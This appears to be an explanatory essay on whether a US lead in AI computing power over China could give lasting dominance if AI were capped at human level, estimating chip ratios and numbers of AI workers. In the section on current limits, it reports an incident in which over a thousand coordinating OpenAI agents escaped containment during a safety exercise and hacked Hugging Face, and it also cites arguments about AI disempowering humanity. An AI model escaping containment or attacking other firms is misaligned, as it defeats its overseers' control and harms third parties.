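# Could a lead in computing power give one side lasting dominance if AI is capped at human level?

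## The question, and what a human-level cap leaves open

States and companies that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) compete partly over *compute*, the processing capacity of the AI chips they own or rent. Most arguments that a lead in AI could settle a contest between great powers assume that the side with more compute will train the better system and win because of it. Suppose, though, that no AI system could be better at its work than a skilled person. Extra compute could not raise systems above that level, but it would still let a state run more of them. A state with ten times its rival's compute could run roughly ten times as many. Could an advantage in numbers alone decide the contest for good?

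A *human-level cap* keeps each AI system no more able than a skilled human but doesn't limit how many copies run. An *AI worker* is one running copy of a capped system, doing the work of one skilled person. The cap is hypothetical, but it is useful because it lets us consider the effect of more AI systems separately from the effect of better ones, which in practice arrive together.

The strongest claim about an AI lead is that it could bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its "technological and other advantages" are enough "to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition quoted in Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. People who expect such an advantage usually expect it to come from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.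 *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and describes two mechanisms behind it. The first is that AI systems take over AI research, so the leader's advantage compounds. The second is that the resulting systems design and operate weapons against which older forces have no defence. A human-level cap would remove most of the first mechanism, since research could no longer produce AI smarter than humans, but it would not obviously remove the second.

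Two older arguments suggest that the second might be enough. Sotala points out that an attacker needs only one offensive capability that beats the defences against it. Where attack is easier than defence, as it may be in biological warfare, a fairly small edge in that field could be enough, without a large gap in general intelligence. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues from numbers that AIs with "human-like skills" and a population about as large as humanity's would pose a "civilization-level problem" if they set out to disempower people. Both arguments concern AI attacking humans who have little AI of their own. In a contest between two states that both run AI workers, the follower can also use a large artificial workforce for defence. So neither argument settles the matter, though together they make the possibility hard to dismiss.

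### Quality, speed and numbers

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes his three kinds of superintelligence. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. According to the entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires the group's overall performance to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The definition does not require any individual member to be bright.

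Capping AI at human-level ability limits the quality of its work. It does not limit the AI's speed, its working hours, the number of copies or the cost of each copy, unless the cap also covers those.

How much room that leaves is easy to underestimate. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described in *The Adolescence of Technology* a model whose training hardware could afterwards run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei had a much abler system in mind than a capped one, so the figures serve only as an illustration. Take one million copies at the bottom of that range. Each does ten hours' work in an hour, and each can run for all 168 hours of the week, where an office worker puts in about 40. The million copies then supply as many working hours as 42 million people, and no copy has done anything beyond a skilled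 person. (Amodei adds that slow software and the slow physical world may hold such a model back, which would shrink the figure, perhaps by a lot.)

Halving the compute that each copy needs also doubles the workforce that the same chips can run. The researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar point about hardware in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, saying that where AI does the work, doubling computing performance translates "pretty directly" into a doubling or better of the effective labour supply. Two sides with the same cap and the same number of chips could therefore have very different amounts of AI labour.

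Whether more minds can substitute for better ones is a harder question. Numbers are an even weaker substitute than speed. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a group can use its size only on tasks that split into parallel parts, and that communication between the parts adds overhead. In the guide's example, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Companies face the same limit on a larger scale. *Are corporations superintelligent* grants that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could, but observes that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute.

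Running many AI agents does help with one class of problem, which includes military problems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers technical problems that take doctoral-level expertise to solve but whose solutions are easy to check, such as designing shaped charges, searching for code-breaking algorithms in number theory, and detecting undersea vehicles. For these it makes sense to deploy AI agents even if each attempt has a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *N* attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With one chance in a thousand per attempt, 500 attempts produce a success about 39% of the time and 5,000 attempts about 99% of the time. A side that can make 500 attempts in a month could therefore raise its chance of success that month from about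 39% to 99% with ten times the compute.

Two things weaken the result. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so extra copies help less than independent attempts would. The follower in this example can also still complete its 5,000 attempts, though it takes ten months instead of one.

The returns look even worse for open-ended science. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances flat. Goetz's explanation was that the scientific community is organised in a way that prevents it from absorbing most of what it produces. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy discoveries had already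 been made. Many laboratories could have done the first graphene experiments, but within a few years a publishable one had become "insanely hard". The physicist also doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing progress. That reply seems right, and lists of great advances may also have room for only so many entries per generation. But under either Goetz's explanation or the physicist's, each additional mind adds less than the one before, so a side with ten times the researchers should not expect ten times the discoveries.

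In Bostrom's scheme, the three kinds of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but they have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually build the others. A large enough body of human-level workers could therefore design a machine of superhuman quality. That machine is the one thing a cap forbids them to build, and the cap holds only as long as whoever commands them decides against breakout, which means abandoning the cap.

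### Where a cap might come from

A human-level cap could come from engineering. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a research proposal from an AI safety company, describes systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Designers would understand the parts of these systems well enough to keep their abilities within a human-like range. The project would succeed if the systems could replace the humans in an organisation without drastically changing how it behaves. Conjecture also hoped to use them for "vastly accelerating" work on AI safety, which workers of human ability could probably do only if they were very numerous or ran fast.

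A cap could also come from law. In September 2026 the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the forbidden systems as those that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would rule out AI workers altogether. By the time the sponsors unveiled the bill, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported a definition covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, along with any that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. On its own, the first half of that definition would cap AI at human level without limiting the number of copies.

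But the bill would also outlaw any system able "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill. A workforce of human-level AI programmers would surely fall under this ban. Cappelletti reported that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

A treaty could set the limit in terms of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text, restricts the number of operations used to train a model, on the grounds that operations are relatively easy to define and measure. This limits how capable a system can become, but on its own it doesn't restrict how many copies someone runs afterwards.

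The physicist Anthony Aguirre went further in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposed one ceiling on the total computation behind any model output, starting at 10^27 operations, and another on the rate of computation, starting at 10^20 operations per second. Elsewhere in the essay, he says such limits are meant to hold AI's general capability to "approximately human level". The rate ceiling applies to a connected system, so it limits both speed and the size of any tightly linked group of copies. A country with more chips could still run more separate groups, each below the ceiling.

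None of these limits constrains the leading systems of 2026, which already exceed human experts at some tasks. Amadori and colleagues record that in 2025 an OpenAI model placed second to a human in the world finals of a programming contest. Nobody limits the number of AI agents either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents, coordinating with one another, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face.

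### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A side can be ahead for a while, stay ahead, dominate economically, or have the power to dominate everyone. People writing about AI often conflate these outcomes and end up using evidence for a modest one to support a drastic one.

The early Cold War shows that a lead can fall well short of lasting dominance. In the late 1940s only the United States had practical atomic weapons, the most powerful weapons yet built, and the means to deliver them. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, notes that both governments knew this lead would be short, because a Soviet programme was under way with help from spies. It is open to dispute whether the lead was ever decisive. In the discussion beneath Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities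 and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have finished it.

For a lead to last, something has to keep the follower from closing the gap. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's hope that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", but the difficulty is in turning one into the other. A lead can also last without growing into dominance. A country could stay three times ahead of its neighbour for fifty years and never be able to give it orders.

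Economic dominance concerns income and output. It may arise through what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance. But income alone does not protect assets from being taken by force. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 7*, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets this way than to start seizing the world's resources unpunished.

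Bostrom's term refers to dominating everyone, which is a very high bar. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. It also depends on the opposition. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Pimpale's definition is easier to apply. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, without help, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Bostrom kept will separate from ability. Pimpale joins them because a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, gives no decisive advantage. The atomic monopoly is again the example. Some American officers urged a preventive war,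 and Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths.

### The chain from chips to dominance

For a compute lead under a human-level cap to be decisive, five things have to hold in turn.

1. One side has more usable compute than its rival, by a wide margin.
2. The extra compute runs correspondingly more AI workers.
3. The extra workers produce more of what matters, including research and weapons, and do not spend their time waiting for laboratories, factories or one another.
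4. The resulting gap survives trade, imitation and theft, at least for long enough to use it.
5. The leader can turn its greater output into military power that the rival can neither withstand nor deter.

The claim that the lead is decisive fails if any link breaks. Someone who takes the compute lead as given, and gives each of the other four links a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only a 24% chance. The usual objections to decisive strategic advantage challenge particular links. Among those Pimpale collects, the need for physical experiments and large amounts of power could limit output, leaked secrets could close the gap, and the victim's surviving nuclear weapons could block the final step. With a narrow edge in a single kind of weapon, as Sotala describes, the leader would not have to outgrow its rival's whole economy first. But its workers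 would still have to develop the weapon before the rival's workers found a defence, and the leader would then have to escape retaliation.

The chain can also hold through the fourth link and break at the fifth. One side could then stay far richer than the other for decades without being able to dictate to it, and states would still have good reason to want the chips.

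## Measuring the compute lead

Estimates of US AI compute in 2026 range from about 6 times China's to more than 40 times. Much of that spread comes from counting different things. Judging whether one side could run ten times as many AI workers requires a count that fits that question, and the choice of count can nearly halve the estimated ratio.

In December 2026, Pilz and Khan's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* projected the compute lead at the end of the year in four ways.

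| What they compare | American compute per unit of Chinese compute |
| --- | --- |
| Chips located in each country | about 11 |
| Chips each country's companies can use, wherever they are | 8.1 |
| Processing capacity of the five largest AI developers on each side | 10 (80% interval: 6 to 18) |
| Memory bandwidth of the same developers | 6.2 |

Nobody outside the companies has a full inventory of who holds which chips, so these figures rest on incomplete evidence about sales, smuggling and rental. The usual method is to estimate how many chips of each type a country has, multiply each number by that type's performance, and add up the results. Pilz and Khan give a one-in-five chance that the true ratio for the five developers lies outside their interval of 6 to 18. But an error about the number of smuggled chips, for example, would shift several of the four ratios in the same direction, so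 the order of the ratios is probably more reliable than any single ratio.

Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. That position could bias their estimate in either direction, since a large lead suggests the controls work and a small one suggests they need strengthening. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which also weights each country's stock of chips by performance, put the ratio earlier in 2026 at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The agreement between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but both may draw on the same sales data.

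### Where the chips are and who uses them

Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of these chips in a Norwegian data centre. ByteDance rented them through a Singaporean subsidiary from Nscale, a British firm whose stock-market filings did not mention ByteDance by name. Analysts who count chips by location would include these in neither the American nor the Chinese total. To include them in China's total, they would have to count by user and know that the subsidiary belongs to ByteDance.

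When one side has far more chips, reassigning a small share of them to the other changes the ratio a lot. If the ratio is 11 to 1, moving 3% of the American total to the Chinese total lowers it to 8 to 1. Cloud providers know how many chips Chinese companies rent, but they don't publish the number. According to the post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, US-based cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from that year). The post can give only upper and lower bounds on how much of this Chinese companies rent.

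Sometimes it is unclear even who is using the compute. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American hardware also helps Chinese models spread. If a Brazilian bank runs a Chinese model on American chips, the AI workers are doing Brazilian work, whoever trained the model. If the contest is over who has more AI workers, it makes sense to credit the compute to whoever directs them.

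That favours the count by user in ordinary times. In a confrontation it could mislead, because the follower might lose its rented chips overnight. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warn that foreign providers could throttle or cut off a state's access in a crisis. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), put the compute that Chinese companies legally tapped abroad at up to a quarter of their total. Take a quarter away from the Chinese side and a ratio of 8.1 becomes 10.8, almost exactly the ratio by location. (The match may be partly luck, since American companies also run chips abroad.)

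### Processing speed and memory bandwidth

The computing power of different chips is usually added up in *B300-equivalents*. One B300-equivalent is the 8-bit throughput of an Nvidia B300 chip, meaning the number of calculations it can do each second on numbers with 8-bit precision. But a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and the rate at which it can fetch them is its *memory bandwidth*.

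The job determines whether a chip is limited by its processing speed or by how fast it can read memory. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read through the model's parameters, its stored numbers. If those fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 8 terabytes a second, it can read through them 80 times a second. A single copy of the model therefore cannot write more than 80 pieces a second, however fast the chip calculates, though some techniques partly get around this. When the chip runs many copies together, each reading serves all of them, and with enough copies processing speed becomes the limit again. Training also uses each fetched number many times, so it depends more on processing speed.

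The American lead among the five largest developers is 10 to 1 in processing but 6.2 to 1 in bandwidth. The American developers' hardware therefore has about 1.6 times as much processing capacity per unit of bandwidth as the Chinese developers' hardware. The older or deliberately weakened Nvidia chips in Chinese hands probably explain some of this difference. Chips from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, seem a less likely cause, because AI Frontiers finds that Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, is about 32% ahead of Huawei's 910C in processing but 50% ahead in bandwidth.

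The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, compared the H200 with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and also found that the gap depends on the task. It estimated that the two are nearly equal on many tasks that involve running a finished model, but that Blackwell has an advantage of up to five times on the tasks that suit it best and 1.5 times in training. A Chinese lab with access to H200s could therefore build an equally capable training cluster for about 50% more money. The think tank added that Blackwell's advantage could grow if developers learn to use its low-precision arithmetic.

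Under a human-level cap, compute goes mostly to running finished systems, because nobody may train systems above the limit. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more here than in arguments about who will train the best model. The effective lead in capacity to run AI workers may be somewhere between 6 to 1 and 10 to 1, depending on how well each side shares memory reads among copies.

The speed of the links between chips also matters, mainly for training and for models too large to fit on one chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's own networking technology has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. That is still a large improvement on the standard connection it supplements, which has less than a tenth of Nvidia's bandwidth. Slow links would affect many separate AI workers, each running on a few chips, less than one enormous training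 run.

### The stock and the yearly additions

The largest gap appears in estimates of annual chip production. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites Institute for Progress estimates that American production in 2026 will be about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The American lead would then be between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1.

"American" production here means chips designed by American companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's best chips, which go to buyers in many countries. Chinese companies buy them too, legally or otherwise, and Epoch AI reports that Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. China's domestic chip output is therefore a poor measure of how much compute it adds in a year.

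Legal sales alone can shrink the American lead. TIME reported that export rules announced in January 2026 could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s. An H200 has roughly two-fifths of a B300's 8-bit throughput, so that would be about 360,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the year. Counting those chips as Chinese rather than American would cut the yearly American-to-Chinese ratio from 43–111 to 1 down to 13–16 to 1. According to AI Frontiers, the same rules permit as many as 2 million sales, since they let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do.

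The ratio of the two sides' computing stocks moves slowly towards the ratio of their yearly additions. For example, a leader with 10 units might add 10 more in the next year while a follower with 1 unit adds two-thirds of a unit. The ratio of additions would then be 15 to 1, but the ratio of stocks would be only 12 to 1. The stock is the right measure of how many AI workers each side can run today. The additions are more useful for judging where the lead is heading.

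Most forecasts that count only Chinese-made chips have been unfavourable to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumed that Huawei would raise its production from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips would improve faster and their production would grow faster. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, still uses an older process because export controls prevent it from buying the newest equipment.

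### A smaller total in one project

A country's total compute doesn't measure how concentrated that compute is. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. But American chips were spread among many companies, and the group expected the leading American project to have 15% to 20% of world compute in 2026 and 2027. If China put 10 of its 15 percentage points into one national project, the largest American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the largest Chinese one.

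Let *R* be the ratio of the leader's national compute to the follower's, *a* the share of the leader's compute in its largest project, and *b* the share of the follower's compute in its own largest project. The leader's largest project has *R* × *a* / *b* times as much compute as the follower's, so the follower has the bigger project whenever *b* is more than *R* times *a*.

Pilz and Khan forecast an American lead of 8.1 to 1 in compute, counted by user. At that ratio, if China put all its compute into one project, it would pass the largest American project only if the American project used less than about 12% of American compute. That condition is demanding but not absurd. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, which would be about a third of the American total. If Google put all of that into one project, China could not match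 it. If Google put in a third and used the rest for search, cloud customers and other work, the project would have about 11% of American compute, and a fully concentrated Chinese project would be slightly larger.

There is little sign of such concentration so far. Pilz and Khan's table puts the American lead at 10 to 1 among the top five developers and 8.1 to 1 nationally. If both figures use the same units, they imply that the American five hold a somewhat larger share of their country's compute than the Chinese five hold of theirs. This is weak evidence, because the interval is wide and the figures cover five companies rather than a single project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, however, China began concentrating its compute in 2026. The group called quick and nearly complete Chinese centralisation a conservative assumption, chosen to favour China. Centralising would also take chips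 from companies that use them to serve customers.

The argument assumes that AI prowess depends on compute in a single project, which is reasonable when the prize is a better model. Under a cap, ten scattered projects can together run about as many AI workers as one merged project with the same chips. Concentration would then mostly help a government that wanted to turn a large workforce to one purpose at short notice, such as a weapons programme. The national total therefore matters more in a capped contest than in an open race, though only to the extent that the state can direct it. (What a single firm could do with its own share is a separate matter.)

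### What is moving the ratio now

The biggest recent change is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that administers export controls, which came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, with an exception for qualifying buyers based in the United States.

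That exception could affect both sides of the ratio. American companies, which have trouble building enough data centres at home, could take over the hardware that Chinese tenants lose, according to Political Wire's extract from the *Wall Street Journal*. If the Chinese side lost a quarter of its compute and the American side gained that quarter, an American-to-Chinese ratio of 8.1 would rise to about 11.1.

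The rule may not catch everything. Six months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that BIS had few tools to restrict remote access to data centres inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Enforcement abroad has been slow. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department stalled for months before restricting Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that investigators suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. On 23 November, after a public scandal, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its restricted list.

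Smuggling gets chips into China despite export controls. The AI Futures Project thought that China could smuggle in enough "to stay in the game", and blamed weak enforcement by BIS, which had a budget of only $200 million. Because Huawei makes so few chips, even modest smuggling would matter. For example, a hypothetical 200,000 B300-equivalents smuggled in a year would exceed the highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. An estimate that misses a flow of this size would overstate the American lead.

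Rhodium Group, a research firm, projected how two policies would affect the American compute lead through 2030. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. The lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. In the second, Washington enforces controls on rental and smuggling and revokes the H200 licences. The lead reaches 12 to 1 in 2027 instead of 6 to 1. By 2030 it is 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production falls short, or 5 to 1 if it does well.

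Strict enforcement more than triples the 2030 lead if Chinese chipmakers struggle, but raises it by only about two-thirds if they thrive. So controls on sales and rental would have the least effect when a lasting American lead is already hardest to keep. The AI Futures Project expected significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre. If the United States and its allies also cut off equipment and components, it expected China to stop depending on foreign chips perhaps only in the late 2030s.

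China leads in electricity. It generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the difference as an "electron gap" that could help China narrow the gap in AI. But China needs chips to use that power for AI. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, runs an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 6.89 million B300-equivalents of American production in 2026 would need about 14 gigawatts, the output of 14 typical nuclear plants. Huawei's 160,000 would need about 0.3 gigawatts, or 1.6 gigawatts if they used five times as much power per unit of compute. China has more than enough electricity for every chip it can plausibly make, so for now its surplus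 does little to close the gap.

The United States has the opposite problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China. At the American site, a year's delay would cut about $550 million from a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion, a bigger loss than if electricity prices doubled. Builders will pay a great deal to get power soon, but often can't. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Many operators burn gas on site instead, but large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, is sold out through 2028.

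Estimates based on sales include chips that are waiting for electricity and so can't run AI workers. If a fifth of American chips sat idle for lack of power while every Chinese chip ran, an estimated lead of 8.1 to 1 would be 6.5 to 1 in use. Companies will probably try hard to avoid this because of the money at stake. American technology giants will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, and most of the cost of a data centre is in the chips and servers, which lose value even when idle.

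### Misreading a quoted ratio

The most common mistake is to quote a number without saying whether it counts chips by location, owner or user. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from November 2026, says the United States has "roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China", but doesn't make clear which basis it uses. It also helps to check that both halves of the comparison use the same basis. Rhodium Group counts American compute by location and Chinese compute by user, dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. This leaves out the chips that American firms run overseas, which may be one reason its ratios are lower than those of Pilz and Khan.

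The ratio between two countries' yearly chip production can differ greatly from the ratio between the compute they already have. Writers who use verbs such as "produce", "make" and "ship" usually mean yearly output. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Chinese chip production in 2026 at 1% to 2% of American production, which is easily misread as meaning that the United States has 50 to 100 times as much compute. Their figures for the location of advanced clusters in 2025, about 75% in the United States and 14% in China, give a ratio of little more than 5 to 1.

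Those cluster figures are old, which can lead to another error. The estimates of 5 to 1 for 2025 and 11 to 1 for the end of 2026 come from different methods, so they do not form a trend, although some of the apparent doubling in the lead may be real. A careful writer gives the month that a ratio describes, which is often a year or more before publication.

Chip counts are also unreliable when the chips differ in performance. The Institute for Progress's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) reports that the B30A has half the performance of a B300 and more than 12 times that of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. One B300 therefore has the performance of more than 24 H20s. Any comparison that doesn't convert chips to a common unit, such as the B300-equivalent, could be wrong by that factor.

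Finally, a lead in months describes how good each side's best models are, though people often treat it as a measure of compute. The *Freedom Frequency* essay puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives a gap of up to nine months. Model quality also depends on research talent and on copying between rivals. If both sides reached a human-level cap, the gap in months would fall to zero, but a compute lead of 8 or 10 to 1 would not shrink.

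## Turning compute into a number of AI workers

Chips do no work until someone runs a model on them. How many AI workers they can run depends on the model, the job and the software as well as the hardware. The number follows from five quantities:

workers = chips × share running models × utilisation × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker

A *token* is the piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word, that a language model reads or writes in one step. The share is the fraction of chips that run finished models rather than train new ones or run research experiments. Utilisation is the average fraction of those chips' capacity in use over the week. The fourth term is the number of tokens a busy chip writes each second for all the copies it serves, and the last is the number one copy has to write each second to do a skilled person's job.

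The estimates for the end of 2026 imply roughly 16 million B300-equivalents for American users and 2 million for Chinese users. If half of them run models at 50% utilisation, the equivalent of a quarter of all the chips is busy at any moment. If a busy chip generates 1,000 tokens a second and an AI worker needs 50, each busy chip runs 20 workers. That gives 80 million American AI workers and 10 million Chinese ones. Working 168 hours a week, they supply as many hours as 336 million and 42 million people working 40 hours a week.

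Every input after the chip count is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Some are close to published figures, and others are little better than guesses.

### Checking the inputs

Half is a reasonable share to assume for an AI company, since OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and running models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half is probably too high for a whole country at present. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that Google and Meta used only about 30% of their AI chips to develop general AI, and most of the rest for recommendation systems. Capping AI at human level would raise the share, and a government that needed AI workers quickly could take over chips now used for advertising.

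The best source on chip output is Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It models the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, each worth about one B300-equivalent, as if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Output falls sharply as the input gets longer. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips generate 20 billion tokens a second, or about 5,900 each. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of AI agents that write code, each chip generates about 1,800 a second, and with 128,000, about 150. This is because the chip has to process all the input before it generates anything, and each new token takes more computation when more text precedes it.

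So 1,000 is a reasonable middle value for agents. Long jobs could bring it down a lot, though perhaps not all the way to 150, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, while an agent that keeps its earlier text in memory needn't process it again at each step. The figures already allow for technical losses, because Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reach about 65% of their rated processing speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. The 50% utilisation in the example should therefore cover only idle time, since a second discount for inefficient hardware would count the same loss twice.

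The number of tokens one worker needs is the least certain input. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates it in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 a second. The second uses the tokens GPT-5 spent on software tasks that take a person an hour. These typically took between 100,000 and a million tokens, or 28 to 278 for each second of the person's time. A comment on the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* supports the upper end. Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each of its automated researchers, which buys at most about a million tokens at the company's prices. The number also varies by job. GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than the estimate from human thinking speed would suggest.

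With the chip counts, share and utilisation fixed, the other two inputs give these results:

| Case | Tokens per second, busy chip | Tokens per second, one worker | American workers | Chinese workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-number example | 1,000 | 50 | 80 million | 10 million |
| Short inputs, human thinking pace | 5,900 | 8.3 | 2.8 billion | 355 million |
| Coding agents, frugal | 1,800 | 28 | 257 million | 32 million |
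| Very long inputs, wasteful | 150 | 278 | 2.2 million | 270,000 |

Estimates of the American AI workforce range from about 2 million to nearly 3 billion, so the figure of 80 million deserves little weight. But the ratio between the two sides is 8 to 1 in every row, because an error about how many tokens a job takes applies to both sides and cancels out. We can therefore be fairly confident about which side has more AI workers, even though we know very little about how many there are.

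The ratio of American to Chinese AI workers changes only when the two sides differ. If China ran models on 80% of its chips and the United States on 50%, the American lead would fall from 8:1 to 5:1. American developers' lead in memory bandwidth is only about 60% as large as their lead in processing, and reducing the 8:1 national lead by the same proportion would also leave about 5:1.

The count of 80 million workers also assumes that each copy can do the job on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a person to correct it every few hours is less than a full worker.

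### Earlier estimates of the AI population

Karnofsky expected whoever built the first human-level system to be able to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The estimate assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky had a date around 2036 in mind, but hardware has improved faster than that. A B300 is rated at about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 16 million of them could in principle perform 2.5 × 10^30 operations in a year. At 10^14 operations a second per worker, and with the same share and utilisation as in the example, the American chips would run 200 million workers. This figure is for a whole country's chips, while Karnofsky's was for a single developer.

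Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar number in 2024 by a different method. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, starts from tens of millions of A100-type chips, an older Nvidia model, each renting for $1 an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, $1 bought 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, which gives 200 million human equivalents, or 100 million if half the chips are used for experiments.

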